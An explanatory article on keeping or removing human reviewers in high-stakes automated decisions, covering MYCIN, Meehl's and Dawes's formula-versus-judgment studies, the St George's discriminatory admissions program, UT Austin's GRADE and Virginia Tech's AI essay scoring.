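# Keeping or removing the human reviewer in high-stakes AI decisions

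## Systems that advise and systems that decide

An AI system used for a serious decision can advise a person who then decides, or decide and act by itself. Hospitals, insurers, courts, universities and benefit agencies have faced this choice, and many have chosen something in between, where a person approves, monitors or audits what the software does. The choice affects how good the decisions are, how long people wait for them and who answers for the mistakes. "Human oversight" can mean that a doctor reads every case or only one in a hundred, so this section begins with one small decision and varies the design around it.

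A patient with high blood pressure is nearly out of tablets and asks for a refill. An AI system checks the request against the medical record and finds no reason to refuse. (Utah has a pilot of AI prescription renewals.) At one clinic, the system sends a doctor its recommendation, and the pharmacy receives nothing until the doctor approves. At another, the system alerts the doctor and sends the prescription two hours later unless she stops it. At a large online clinic, the system sends the prescription immediately, and a doctor later audits a sample of the month's refills.

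If the doctor does nothing because she is busy, ill or asleep, the outcome depends on the system's design. If the refill waits in her queue, the patient gets no tablets. This design has a human in the loop, which means that no output takes effect until a person approves it. If she has two hours to object, the tablets arrive because her silence counts as consent. She is then a human on the loop, which means that outputs take effect unless a person watching steps in. At the online clinic, the tablets also arrive, but nobody showed her the case. That decision is autonomous, which means that the output takes effect without a person seeing the case first, and people learn of it through audit, complaint or appeal.

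The last two designs can be nearly the same in practice. If a two-hour window opens at three in the morning, when no doctor is on duty, the patient is in the same position as a patient of the online clinic.

In decision support, the system recommends and a person decides, as with the doctor's queue. Most decision support has a human in the loop, but "decision support" refers to who decides, while "human in the loop" refers to what happens when approval is missing.

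Engineers asked the same question about machines long before they asked it about medical AI. Thomas Sheridan's levels of automation, a ranking often used to study pilots and plant operators, can be read as a scale of authority, as Smart Information Flow Technologies (2005) does. At level 7 the machine may act on its own but must report to the user, and at level 10 it needs no prior approval to act.

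Labels on real products do not follow these lines. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes American doctors use to bill for procedures. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts AI services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a clinical conclusion without a physician's involvement. The AMA divides this class into three levels using something close to the do-nothing test. At Level I, a physician must implement or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the physician has a reasonable chance to stop an impending action. At Level III, the software starts treatment, which continues unless a physician intervenes. A Level I product is therefore billed as "autonomous" even though it has a human in the loop.

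Academic use of these labels is no more reliable. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates the human on the loop with software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials. The software handles most reports alone and flags the ones it cannot interpret. If nobody can intervene before an unflagged report goes through, each of those reports is an autonomous decision under the do-nothing test, even if the system as a whole is labelled "human on the loop".

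*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Statistical prediction means combining the facts of a case by a fixed formula or model rather than by a person's judgment. A formula that turns a patient's age, kidney function and missed refills into a probability of harm makes a statistical prediction, whether a doctor reads the number or a program acts on it.

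### The two senses of "expert system"

The term "expert system" has historically meant a program that reasons from rules taken from human experts. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by the builders of one such program, defines it more exactly as an AI program that offers expert-level solutions to complex problems, is understandable to people, and can easily take in new knowledge. The main parts of an expert system are a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies them to a case.

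In the debate over human reviewers, "expert system" has also come to mean any system that replaces the expert as decider. A neural network that refuses a loan by itself is an expert system in this sense, even though it contains no expert's rules. Some speakers use the phrase in nearly the opposite way. In AAPC's *Get Ready for These AI Updates in CPT 2023*, Richard Frank, a member of the AMA's coding panel, applies it to advanced computing that augments the physician.

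MYCIN, the best-known of the early expert systems, used experts' rules but never replaced the experts. Researchers in medicine and computer science at Stanford University began it in 1972. They first planned a monitor that would check doctors' antibiotic prescriptions and warn about bad ones. It would have needed data from three separate hospital computers, and it would first have had to be expert in choosing antibiotics itself. The group instead built a consultant, which asked doctors questions and gave advice based on the answers they typed in. On the opening screen, reproduced in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, doctors read that the program existed "to advise you".

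### How MYCIN reasoned

The original program had 200 rules, and by 1978 it had almost 500. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* prints several in English. Rule 037 concerns a bacterium whose identity is still uncertain. If it is gram-negative in a laboratory dye test, rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

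The .8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 that an expert attached to the rule. A value of +1 means the conclusion is certainly true, and −1 means the evidence has disproved it. Zero means either that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against the conclusion is equally strong.

Facts about the patient carried certainty factors too. In Shortliffe's worked example, the gram-negative stain has a value of 1.0, the rod shape .8 and the aerobic growth .6. The program took the lowest of these, .6, as the certainty of the rule's "if" part. The strength of the conclusion depended on this .6 and on the rule's own certainty factor of .8. If any condition had a value of .2 or less, the program would have treated it as false and not applied the rule.

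MYCIN worked backwards through such rules. It started with those that could identify the organism, then looked for the facts they required and prompted the doctor for any that were missing. The doctor could ask why a fact was needed or how MYCIN had reached a conclusion, and the program would answer from its rules.

### The 1979 evaluation

An earlier test of MYCIN was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the computer. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) avoided this problem. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from a written summary. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received.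 Eight outside specialists then rated all the prescriptions, in random order and uniform format, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist judged it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority of raters (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable pathogen |
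|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, two ratings out of eighty ahead of the best faculty member. The faculty average was 55.5%. A statistical test found differences among the prescribers (p < 0.01), but that comparison included the student, who scored 30%, and it does not establish that MYCIN was better than the faculty. It is fair to say that MYCIN did as well as the specialists on these ten cases.

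Like MYCIN, the treating doctors missed no treatable pathogen, but they did so by prescribing widely. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight one drug or none would have been enough. In all three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many of the raters wanted broader cover.

Yu and colleagues asked experts to judge prescriptions on paper. No patient in the study received a drug on MYCIN's advice, so the study could not show whether patients would have done better. The experts also disagreed a good deal. Even the top-rated prescriber received "not acceptable" in 35% of ratings, and in one case two specialists rejected the tuberculosis drugs that most of their colleagues endorsed.

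### Why MYCIN never entered routine care

The group had planned to test the program on hospital wards. *Major Lessons from This Work* records that the test never took place and that work on the infectious-disease rules ended in 1978, before the favourable evaluation was published.

The builders' reasons for stopping, given in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, mostly concern convenience. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour or an hour. Most physicians seemed content with how they chose antibiotics and felt no need for advice. Two of the medical experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to move on to better designs. Yu and colleagues had listed legal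 implications among the open questions, but the builders do not give liability as a reason.

MYCIN's builders predicted that doctors would reject the program, but they never tested this. Their next system, ONCOCIN, gives the prediction some support. It advised on chemotherapy, replaced a form that doctors already filled in by hand, and took five to seven minutes. It went into limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. MYCIN's knowledge was out of date within five years as new antibiotics arrived.

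### When the person and the system disagree

A system that gives advice is useful only if the person using it can tell good advice from bad. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. For example, the system recommends a refill, but the doctor refuses it because the patient mentioned fainting on the phone. In an escalation, the system passes a case to a person because it is uncertain or because a rule requires it. For example, the software might send a refill request to the doctor because two records give different doses for the same tablet.

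In approve-only automation, the system can approve a case on its own but must refer refusals and doubtful cases to a person. For example, a clinic might let software renew a stable patient's blood-pressure tablets but have a doctor review every proposed refusal. This makes sense where a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval, which is plausible for blood-pressure tablets but much less so for opioids.

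A human in the loop may also fail to act as a check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A doctor shows it by approving a doubled dose because the screen has marked it "safe", even though the old dose is visible just below. Nominal review is a fault in the job, where a person signs the decision but lacks the time, information or authority to change it. A doctor with 400 refills to sign in an hour has nine seconds for each, which is too little time to review them, however vigilant the doctor is.

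Approval rates can be close to 100% when reviewers are careless, when they have too little time, or when the system is nearly always right. An approval rate therefore reveals little without a measure of how often the reviewer catches real errors. Training may help a careless reviewer, but it does nothing for one who has nine seconds to review a case. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) argues more generally that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A doctor who used to write prescriptions and now approves them, for example, has a different job and may be worse at it.

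### Outcomes, speed and accountability

The same measures apply to systems that handle prescription refills, bail hearings and benefit claims. The first is outcomes, which means specifying whose outcomes count and how they were measured. A refill system can harm patients by approving a drug that now conflicts with another, or by wrongly refusing a refill. Researchers may measure agreement with doctors, ratings by experts (as with MYCIN) or what later happened to the patients. Agreement with doctors is the easiest to collect, but a system that corrects a doctor's mistake scores lower on it.

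Human review takes up the reviewer's time, and waiting for it can do harm. A patient who runs out of tablets on Friday and gets an approval on Tuesday has gone four days without treatment, and a count of wrongly issued prescriptions would not include those days. Kandikatla and Radeljić favour human review but accept that it can cause delay in emergencies.

Accountability covers the duties to explain a decision, correct it and pay for the damage, and these can fall on different people. If a refill injures someone, the doctor who approved it may have to explain the decision, while only the software company can correct the fault for the next patient, and the clinic's insurer pays. Some laws require a human decision, but a signature does not by itself settle who has which duty, and it can even put the blame on the wrong person. Kandikatla and Radeljić relay a warning about the "moral crumple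 zone", in which clinicians and patients take the blame for failures that began in an opaque machine. The doctor with two hours to object is especially exposed to such blame. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a pilot-control study, describes moving a person from active controller to passive monitor as a problematic design choice, especially when society still holds that person responsible for the result.

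## Formulas against committees in predicting student success

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas almost two decades before work on MYCIN began, and much of their evidence came from universities. A university has to predict how its applicants will do, has the same few numbers about each of them, and can check its predictions against their grades within a year. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected the early comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He used "clinical prediction" to mean a person weighing the facts of a case by judgment, whether in a clinic or elsewhere.

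### Meehl's comparison

Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces, among others, a study of 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in the autumn of 1939. A clerk put each student's high-school rank and aptitude-test score into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, made their own predictions. They had the same two numbers plus further test scores, an eight-page form the student had filled in, notes from a preliminary interview and an interview they conducted themselves.

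Sarbin, who ran the study, correlated both sets of predictions with the students' first-term grades. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions track the outcome perfectly, and 0 means that they are no help. The counsellors reached .35 for the men and .69 for the women. The clerk, who used only two numbers and no interviews, reached .45 and .70. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

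In a larger study by Melton, fourteen counsellors interviewed a total of 543 new students for 45 minutes to an hour each and predicted their grades immediately afterwards. An equation using two numbers had a significantly smaller average error. Eleven of the counsellors did worse than the equation, and the other three did better by margins that could be luck. At Harvard in 1936, three members of the freshman dean's office and an equation all scored in the .60s on a sample of 100 students, and the equation ranked second of the four.

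Meehl counted 16 to 20 such studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinical ones or better. He was cautious about the result because almost all the studies concerned reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training, and little was known about the clinicians' skill. Some of the researchers had also tested an equation on the same people whose results had set its weights, which makes an equation look more accurate than it is.

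### Dawes's study of graduate admissions

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, compared formulas with committee judgment in his own department in 1971. He described the study again in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In the spring of 1969, faculty members rated 111 graduate students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes then asked how well the information available at admission would have predicted these ratings.

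The admissions committee's average rating of each applicant correlated .19 with the later faculty rating. Dawes also built a regression, a formula whose weights are chosen to fit known outcomes, using each applicant's Graduate Record Examination (GRE) score, undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and the selectivity of their undergraduate college. Its predictions correlated .38 with the faculty rating when he tested it on students whose data had not been used to set the weights. Undergraduate grades alone correlated .21 with the faculty rating, according to the investment firm Alpha Architect's summary of the 1971 paper (2013).

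The committee's correlation of .19 is imprecise because it rests on only 23 of the 111 students. Dawes could not use the rest because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year. A standard 95% interval runs from about −.24 to .56, and the formula's .38 lies well inside it, so the Oregon data alone do not establish that the formula was better.

Dawes also put the three facts on a common scale and weighted them equally. This cruder formula gave a correlation of .48. That figure cannot be directly compared with the regression's .40 for the 111 students, because a regression fitted to a group gives the highest correlation that any weighting of the same facts can reach in that group. The .48 must come from a different group of students, or from facts coded differently.

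Equal weights have an advantage when data are scarce. Dawes estimated that a formula needs 15 or 20 past cases for each fact it uses before regression weights beat equal ones on new cases. A department using three facts would need 45 to 60 former students with known outcomes, and many small programmes would wait years to have that many.

### Why a model of the committee can beat the committee

Dawes built another formula to imitate the committee, fitting it to the committee's ratings rather than the students' results. Its scores correlated .25 with later faculty ratings, compared with .19 for the committee's own ratings.

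Two applicants from Dawes's article show how a formula that imitates a committee can do better than the committee. Applicant A has a GRE score of 750 and a GPA of 3.3. Applicant B has 680 and 3.7. Dawes gives the range for serious applicants as 500 to 800 on the GRE and 3.0 to 4.0 for GPA. Rescaled from 0 to 1 over those ranges, A's scores are .83 for the GRE and .30 for GPA, and B's are .60 and .70.

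Suppose the formula that best matches the committee's past ratings gives 60% of the weight to GRE scores and 40% to grades. No member applies exactly those weights to every file. A member who is tired, or who has just read three brilliant transcripts, may give more weight to one number or the other.

| Weight on the GRE | Applicant A | Applicant B | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | .57 | .65 | B |
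| 60% (the committee's average policy) | .62 | .64 | B |
| 70% | .67 | .63 | A |

A reader whose weight drifts between 50% and 70% will rank the same two people differently on different days. The formula always uses 60%, so B always comes first. If the drift is unrelated to how good the applicants are, removing it makes the ranking more accurate on average. Dawes listed fatigue, headaches and boredom among the causes of the drift, in a passage that Alpha Architect quotes. This explanation fails if the reader changes the weights for a good reason, such as knowing that one college grades harshly.

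Models of judges beat the judges in most of the studies Dawes reviewed. In the one published exception he knew of, bank loan officers predicting bankruptcies scored 74% against 72% for models of themselves, but a reanalysis with rescaled data reversed that result. He and a colleague, Corrigan, then ran a harder test with 10,000 randomly weighted formulas for each study. They made sure only that each fact counted in the right direction (higher grades always helped, for example). The table gives the correlations for the three studies of graduate students.

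| What was predicted, and by whom | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades at Illinois, by 80 Illinois graduate students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, by 41 Oregon graduate students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon, by the admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

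Random weights did at least as well as the judges' own weights in all three cases. For the Illinois judges, most of the improvement came from consistency, since a model of their own policy improved their predictions from .33 to .50. At Oregon, consistency added only .06, and the rest of the gain came from replacing the committee's weights. The Illinois figures are more reliable because they are based on 90 students, although the judges there were graduate students and not experienced admissions staff.

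Dawes explained why the exact weights matter so little. If two facts are unrelated, a score that counts the first double and a score that counts the second double still correlate at .80. When the facts go together, as test scores and grades often do, the two scores agree even more closely. His most extreme formula predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. It sorted 40 of 42 couples correctly. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, still uses it to make the general case for simple predictions.

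An expert still has to know that grades matter and turn a letter or a biopsy slide into a number. In a study by Einhorn that Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression combining the individual features they had recorded did.

### The two meta-analyses

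*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, later pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour, which makes the argument less dependent on Oregon's 23 students. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than human judgment on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of the remaining studies, formulas and human judgment were about equally accurate.

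*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covers only education and work, drawing on 17 studies with 25 separate samples. With one possible exception, the experts had all the information the formula used, and in many cases they had more.

| Outcome predicted | Formula | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| *Academic* | | |
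| Grades | .58 | .48 |
| Faculty evaluations, comprehensive exams and degree completion | .47 | .46 |
| *Work* | | |
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |

The case for formulas is stronger in hiring than in admissions. The correlation between predicted and actual job performance was more than 50% higher for formulas than for experts. For grades it was about 20% higher, and for the other academic outcomes it was almost the same. On a stricter estimate of how the formulas would do with new applicants, they lost their advantage on two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not outperform them on any.

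In the near-tie on academic outcomes other than grades, the human results come from three studies with a total of 161 students. The formula predicted better in two of them, including Dawes's. In the third, a 1964 study by Robertson and Hall, faculty ratings reached .74 and the formula .54. This still counts as a case of people doing better, although there were only 38 students and the faculty had a measure of achievement that the formula did not use.

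Bishop and Trout draw the boldest conclusion from this literature, that experts should sometimes hand their cases to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve" and accept the answer. The evidence supports this for some predictions, but it is dated. Kuncel and colleagues searched the literature only up to 2008, and the formulas they compared with experts were mostly regressions and simple averages. Modern models can read essays and recommendation letters, which these formulas could not, so they need to be compared with human readers separately.

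### The students nobody admitted

All of Dawes's Oregon results come from students the department had accepted, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. (Bail data have the same gap, since a defendant held in jail cannot miss a court date.) If everyone admitted has high test scores, the scores differ little within the group and cannot predict much, even if they would have separated good applicants from bad ones in the full pool. Statisticians call this distortion restriction of range.

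Kuncel and colleagues could not correct for this, and they expected a correction to increase the formulas' lead. That is doubtful for Oregon, because the committee's own ratings had helped decide who got in, so selection would have especially narrowed the spread of those ratings. The .19 may therefore understate how well the committee could tell strong applicants from weak ones.

The Illinois and Minnesota studies largely avoid this problem. Their judges predicted results for students they had not selected, so neither the judges nor the formula had affected who was in the group. The formulas still beat the Illinois judges and at least matched the Minnesota counsellors.

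A medical school in Houston, Texas, obtained some of the missing outcomes for rejected applicants by accident. It had already chosen its class when the state legislature required it to take more students, so it admitted applicants it had interviewed and rejected. Richard DeVaul and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1987 that these students did about as well as those the school had first chosen, both in medical school and in their first year of training afterwards.

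Interviews had played a large part in separating the two groups, so the result is evidence against the interviewers' ability to predict performance. It does not show that selection is pointless, because the rejected applicants had looked good enough on paper to get an interview, and the study did not cover those who had not. The study also did not compare the committee with a formula. It is evidence that the interviews, an expensive human step, added little, which is a narrower claim than Dawes's.

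### Aims other than grades

A committee may also want to admit people who will do original research, or people whose schools gave them few chances to score well. Vernon (1996) studied the RAND Graduate School in *The Role of Judgment in Admissions* and concluded that admissions committees face conflicting objectives. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* reports that many departments have considered dropping the GRE to increase equity and diversity. The University of Oregon, where Dawes did his study, now encourages its graduate programmes to review each applicant as a whole person.

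Judgment still counts for a great deal in practice. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) examined admissions to economics PhD programmes from 2013 to 2019. A score built from subjective ratings and features of recommendation letters had more influence on who got in than GRE scores did.

Dawes replied that a formula can include whatever the committee cares about. Someone can score the letters, for example, and the formula can add that score to the grades. This works even for an outcome that nobody can measure, provided people agree on which facts indicate it. In 1970 he proposed a points system for sharing out fellowship cuts among Oregon's departments, and was told "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it could not defend cuts made by intuition.

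The reply is right about consistency. Vernon noted that committees may treat applicants inconsistently, and several aims make that more likely. The studies show that formulas predict grades and job performance better, but they cannot show that a formula serves an aim whose results nobody has recorded. Adding up points also treats each applicant separately, so a department that wants no more than three new students in one laboratory needs a further rule or a person who looks at the whole class.

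Some people object to being judged by numbers at all. Dawes overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her without an interview, and she asked how anyone there could tell what she was like. He wrote that they could not, and that an interview would not have helped, because a GPA records three and a half years of work and a half-hour conversation is a poor substitute. That answers her if she wanted an accurate decision. She may also have wanted a chance to explain herself to someone who could change the result, which greater accuracy does not provide.

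### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to relying on a formula. If a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The formula does not account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data. An applicant's file might contain something similar, such as a year of failed courses that coincided with treatment for cancer.

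An expert who can override the formula will do better than it only by recognising the real exceptions and leaving the other cases alone. The evidence that experts do this is poor. Some of Melton's counsellors knew the equation's predictions when they made their own, and they tended to be less accurate than the equation, although the difference was only of borderline statistical significance. Kuncel and colleagues review research finding that experts' insights beyond the formula add little or nothing to accuracy on average. In admissions, making an exception for one applicant also takes a place from another. Dawes pointed out that the higher-scoring applicant who loses the place might also have had a special talent that nobody looked for.

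Melton's study was more encouraging for decision support. Counsellors who predicted poorly did as well as the good predictors once they could use the statistical table, even though adding human judgment to the statistical predictions did not improve them.

An average can hide a few excellent overrides. A university could allow overrides only for verifiable facts that plainly change the forecast, then record each one and see how the student does. Dawes recommended something similar for clinical psychologists, urging them to write down their predictions in advance so that they could not remember only the successes.

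In 1979 he knew of four universities that used a linear formula to select applicants. All four used it as a first screen, and people then chose among the applicants who scored above a cut-off. This is close to the reverse of approve-only automation, because the formula could refuse an applicant on its own but could not admit one. Unless somebody checked the refusals, an applicant whose low grades came from a year of cancer treatment could be rejected before anyone opened the file.

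## Software that screens university applicants

By 1979, a few universities were already screening applicants with formulas, and a London medical school had nearly finished building its own screening program. Universities have since used software to sort files, score essays and interview applicants. These systems differ in how much of each case a person sees and in whether anyone would notice a wrong score.

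### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places and interviewed about a quarter of them. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to choose whom to interview. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) recounted in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, that the program was meant to save the selectors work and make their choices more consistent. Franglen studied how the selectors graded application forms and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a "90-95% correlation" with theirs. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

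The application form did not ask about race, so the school worked it out from the applicant's surname and place of birth, and the result counted towards the score. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Joe Collier (2020), then a senior lecturer, describes seeing the effect in November 1986, when he walked past the office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering forms. Collier asked Evans to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, which gave a score of 19, and then as female and non-Caucasian, which gave 37. Lower scores were better, so the first version of the applicant would get an interview and the second would not. Evans told him that the program counted much more heavily against non-Caucasian applicants than against women.

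Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under the Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their race or sex. Collier says the program ran for four years, so the total may be as high as 240. A minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, *St. George's medical school*). The school also offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

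Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program had not introduced any new bias, because it reproduced the panel's existing bias. A model that accurately copies a committee's decisions removes their random inconsistency, as Dawes's did, but it keeps any prejudice that most selectors share and applies it to every application. The program's close match with the panel therefore did not show that the selection was fair.

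Human selectors may not have treated these applicants any better. They had made the choices that Franglen copied, and 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. As the editorial pointed out, those percentages prove little unless we know who applied to each school. The program made the discrimination much easier to prove. During a chance visit one afternoon, Collier had it grade the same form again under a different surname. The old panel could not have been tested this way because its members would have remembered the first grading.

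Even so, it took years for anyone outside the admissions office to find out. Evans had raised the problem in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential. Collier wrote four letters to the dean about how the school chose students and received one reply, which did not address his concerns. Interviewers like Collier did not know how the school had calculated the number on each form, and rejected applicants had even less chance of finding out. The commission recommended that everyone involved in selection know what such a program contains, and that no one person be solely responsible for any stage.

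### GRADE at the University of Texas

At St George's, the program in practice rejected applicants autonomously, because its score determined who got an interview. The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin still had a person review every PhD application, though often for only a few minutes.

Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), in *GRADE*, describe the system they built to reduce the time faculty in their department spent reviewing applications. Applications had almost tripled since the early 1990s, and the old process, which gave each file to at least two reviewers, would have taken an estimated 700 hours of faculty time. They trained the system on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012. It used logistic regression, a formula that turns weighted facts into a probability, to estimate how likely the committee was to admit each applicant. Like Franglen's program, GRADE therefore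 predicted the selectors' decisions, and its training data did not include how students later performed.

The training method penalised large weights, which left only 58 of 427 possible features with any weight. High undergraduate grades, a high score on the quantitative part of the GRE and a degree from a well-regarded university all raised the prediction. The prediction also depended on words in recommendation letters. "Best" and "research" were associated with admission, and "good" and "programming" with rejection. The developers left out the applicant's statement of purpose because it did not improve the predictions. They also had no reliable way to extract publications, awards or the reputations of the letter writers.

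GRADE converted each probability into a score from 0 to 5, the scale reviewers already used. In 2013 the department used the scores to divide 588 applications among nine committee members.

| GRADE score | Applications | What the reviewer had to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | 27 | Quick check |
| Between 3.83 and 4.4 | 148 | Full review |
| 3.83 or below | 413 | Quick check |

In a quick check, the reviewer looked for anything the model could not take into account, such as publications or an unusual home university. A reviewer who agreed with GRADE's score could move on without entering another score, but one who disagreed had to do a full review. The committee then reviewed 103 applications a second time, most of them close to the line between admission and rejection, and met to settle the final list.

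A full review took about 20 minutes and a check about four. The committee needed to review 362 files in full and only check another 362, which would take about 145 hours, against an estimated 549 under the old process. Waters and Miikkulainen report this as a 74% saving. Their total leaves out 150 full reviews by committee members who ignored the instruction to check only. At 20 minutes each, these would add 50 hours and reduce the saving to about 64%.

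It is harder to tell whether the decisions got worse. GRADE matched the committee's decision for 87.1% of applicants, but a program that rejected everybody would have matched it for 84.4%. GRADE was more useful for finding weak applications, and could identify, with almost no mistakes, about half of those the committee rejected. However, the committee members had seen GRADE's scores before deciding. A trial the year before was a better test of agreement between the reviewers and the model, because the reviewers didn't see the scores.

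Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed that a low score from an algorithm would "inevitably bias the way you look at" a file. Nobody measured the extent of this automation bias at Texas. Reviewers there did sometimes disagree with GRADE, giving middling scores to some applicants it had placed near the bottom, and the 150 unrequested reviews suggest that several members did not want to rely on a check.

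Waters and Miikkulainen also tested whether gender, ethnicity or national origin would help predict the committee's decisions. The model gave all three zero weight, and they concluded that admissions rested on academic merit. The test suggests only that these facts didn't improve predictions once the model had the applicants' other information. If the model undervalued degrees from women's colleges or historically Black universities, as critics suggested, some groups could still score lower. Manish Raghavan, a Cornell University researcher who studies algorithmic bias, was surprised that there seemed to have been no audit comparing scores across groups.

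The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020 but announced this only on 1 December, while Waters and Miikkulainen were giving a talk about the system to Maryland's physicists. A physics student, Yasmeen Musthafa, had criticised GRADE on Twitter the day before. According to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020), the department first said on Twitter that it had dropped GRADE because such systems could encode bias. The university later said that changes in data and software had made GRADE too hard to maintain. Both reasons may be true, but only the first concerns the applicants. Miikkulainen said that, as far as they could measure, GRADE had added no bias.

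The Register also asked the university whether it had told applicants that an algorithm was screening them, and the university declined to answer. Applicants who did not know about the score were unlikely to ask anyone to correct it.

### Virginia Tech's essay reader

Virginia Tech uses its software more narrowly, to help score application essays. The university received a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, each with four short essays. Two people used to score every essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Since the 2025–26 admissions cycle, one person and one AI model have scored each essay. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), a second person reads the essay if the two scores differ by more than two points.

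Another person reads an essay if the scores from the human reader and the AI differ by three or more points. For example, if the human gives an essay 9, an AI score of 6 triggers another reading, but a 7 does not. This rule is stricter than the old one, under which two human readers could differ by four points without anyone checking.

The AI replaced one of two human readers, so only one person now reads most essays. Admissions staff still make every final decision, as Virginia Tech (2025) emphasised in its announcement.

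Human readers take an average of two minutes per essay, according to *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025). At that speed, reading last year's 230,488 essays once took about 7,700 hours, which is the time saved by removing one of the two human readings. Juan Espinoza, who oversees enrolment at the university, put the saving at "at least 8,000 hours", which fits a rounder count of 250,000 essays. The AI can scan that many in under an hour.

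These figures do not subtract the time people spend on essays where the scores disagree. If the scores disagreed on one essay in ten, the extra readings would take about 770 hours, although the old system had third readings too. The 7,700 hours come to about one working week for each of the university's 200 readers.

Virginia Tech expected to send decisions in late January, a month sooner. It also moved its early application deadline from 15 November to 1 November that year, so the AI may account for only part of the month's difference.

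Espinoza's case for the AI resembles Dawes's case for formulas. He told Gecker that the AI is consistent, whereas "Humans get tired; some days are better than others." Some evidence supports using a model as a second scorer. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found that the models' agreement with human raters was generally moderate to good, though scores can match without being correct.

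The developers trained Virginia Tech's model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. It should catch a reader's occasional lapses, but it is less likely to catch a preference that most of the readers share, because it may have learned the same preference from their work. Two human readers from the same office also have this weakness, but they can differ in background and taste.

Virginia Tech says its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but it does not appear to have published the results. There also seem to be no public figures from the 2025–26 cycle on how often the two scores diverged, which score the second reader supported, or when decisions went out. AACRAO's conference listing *Admissions in the Age of AI* presents the "human+machine" model as a case study for other universities but gives no results. There is no public sign that the two-point rule has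 changed since.

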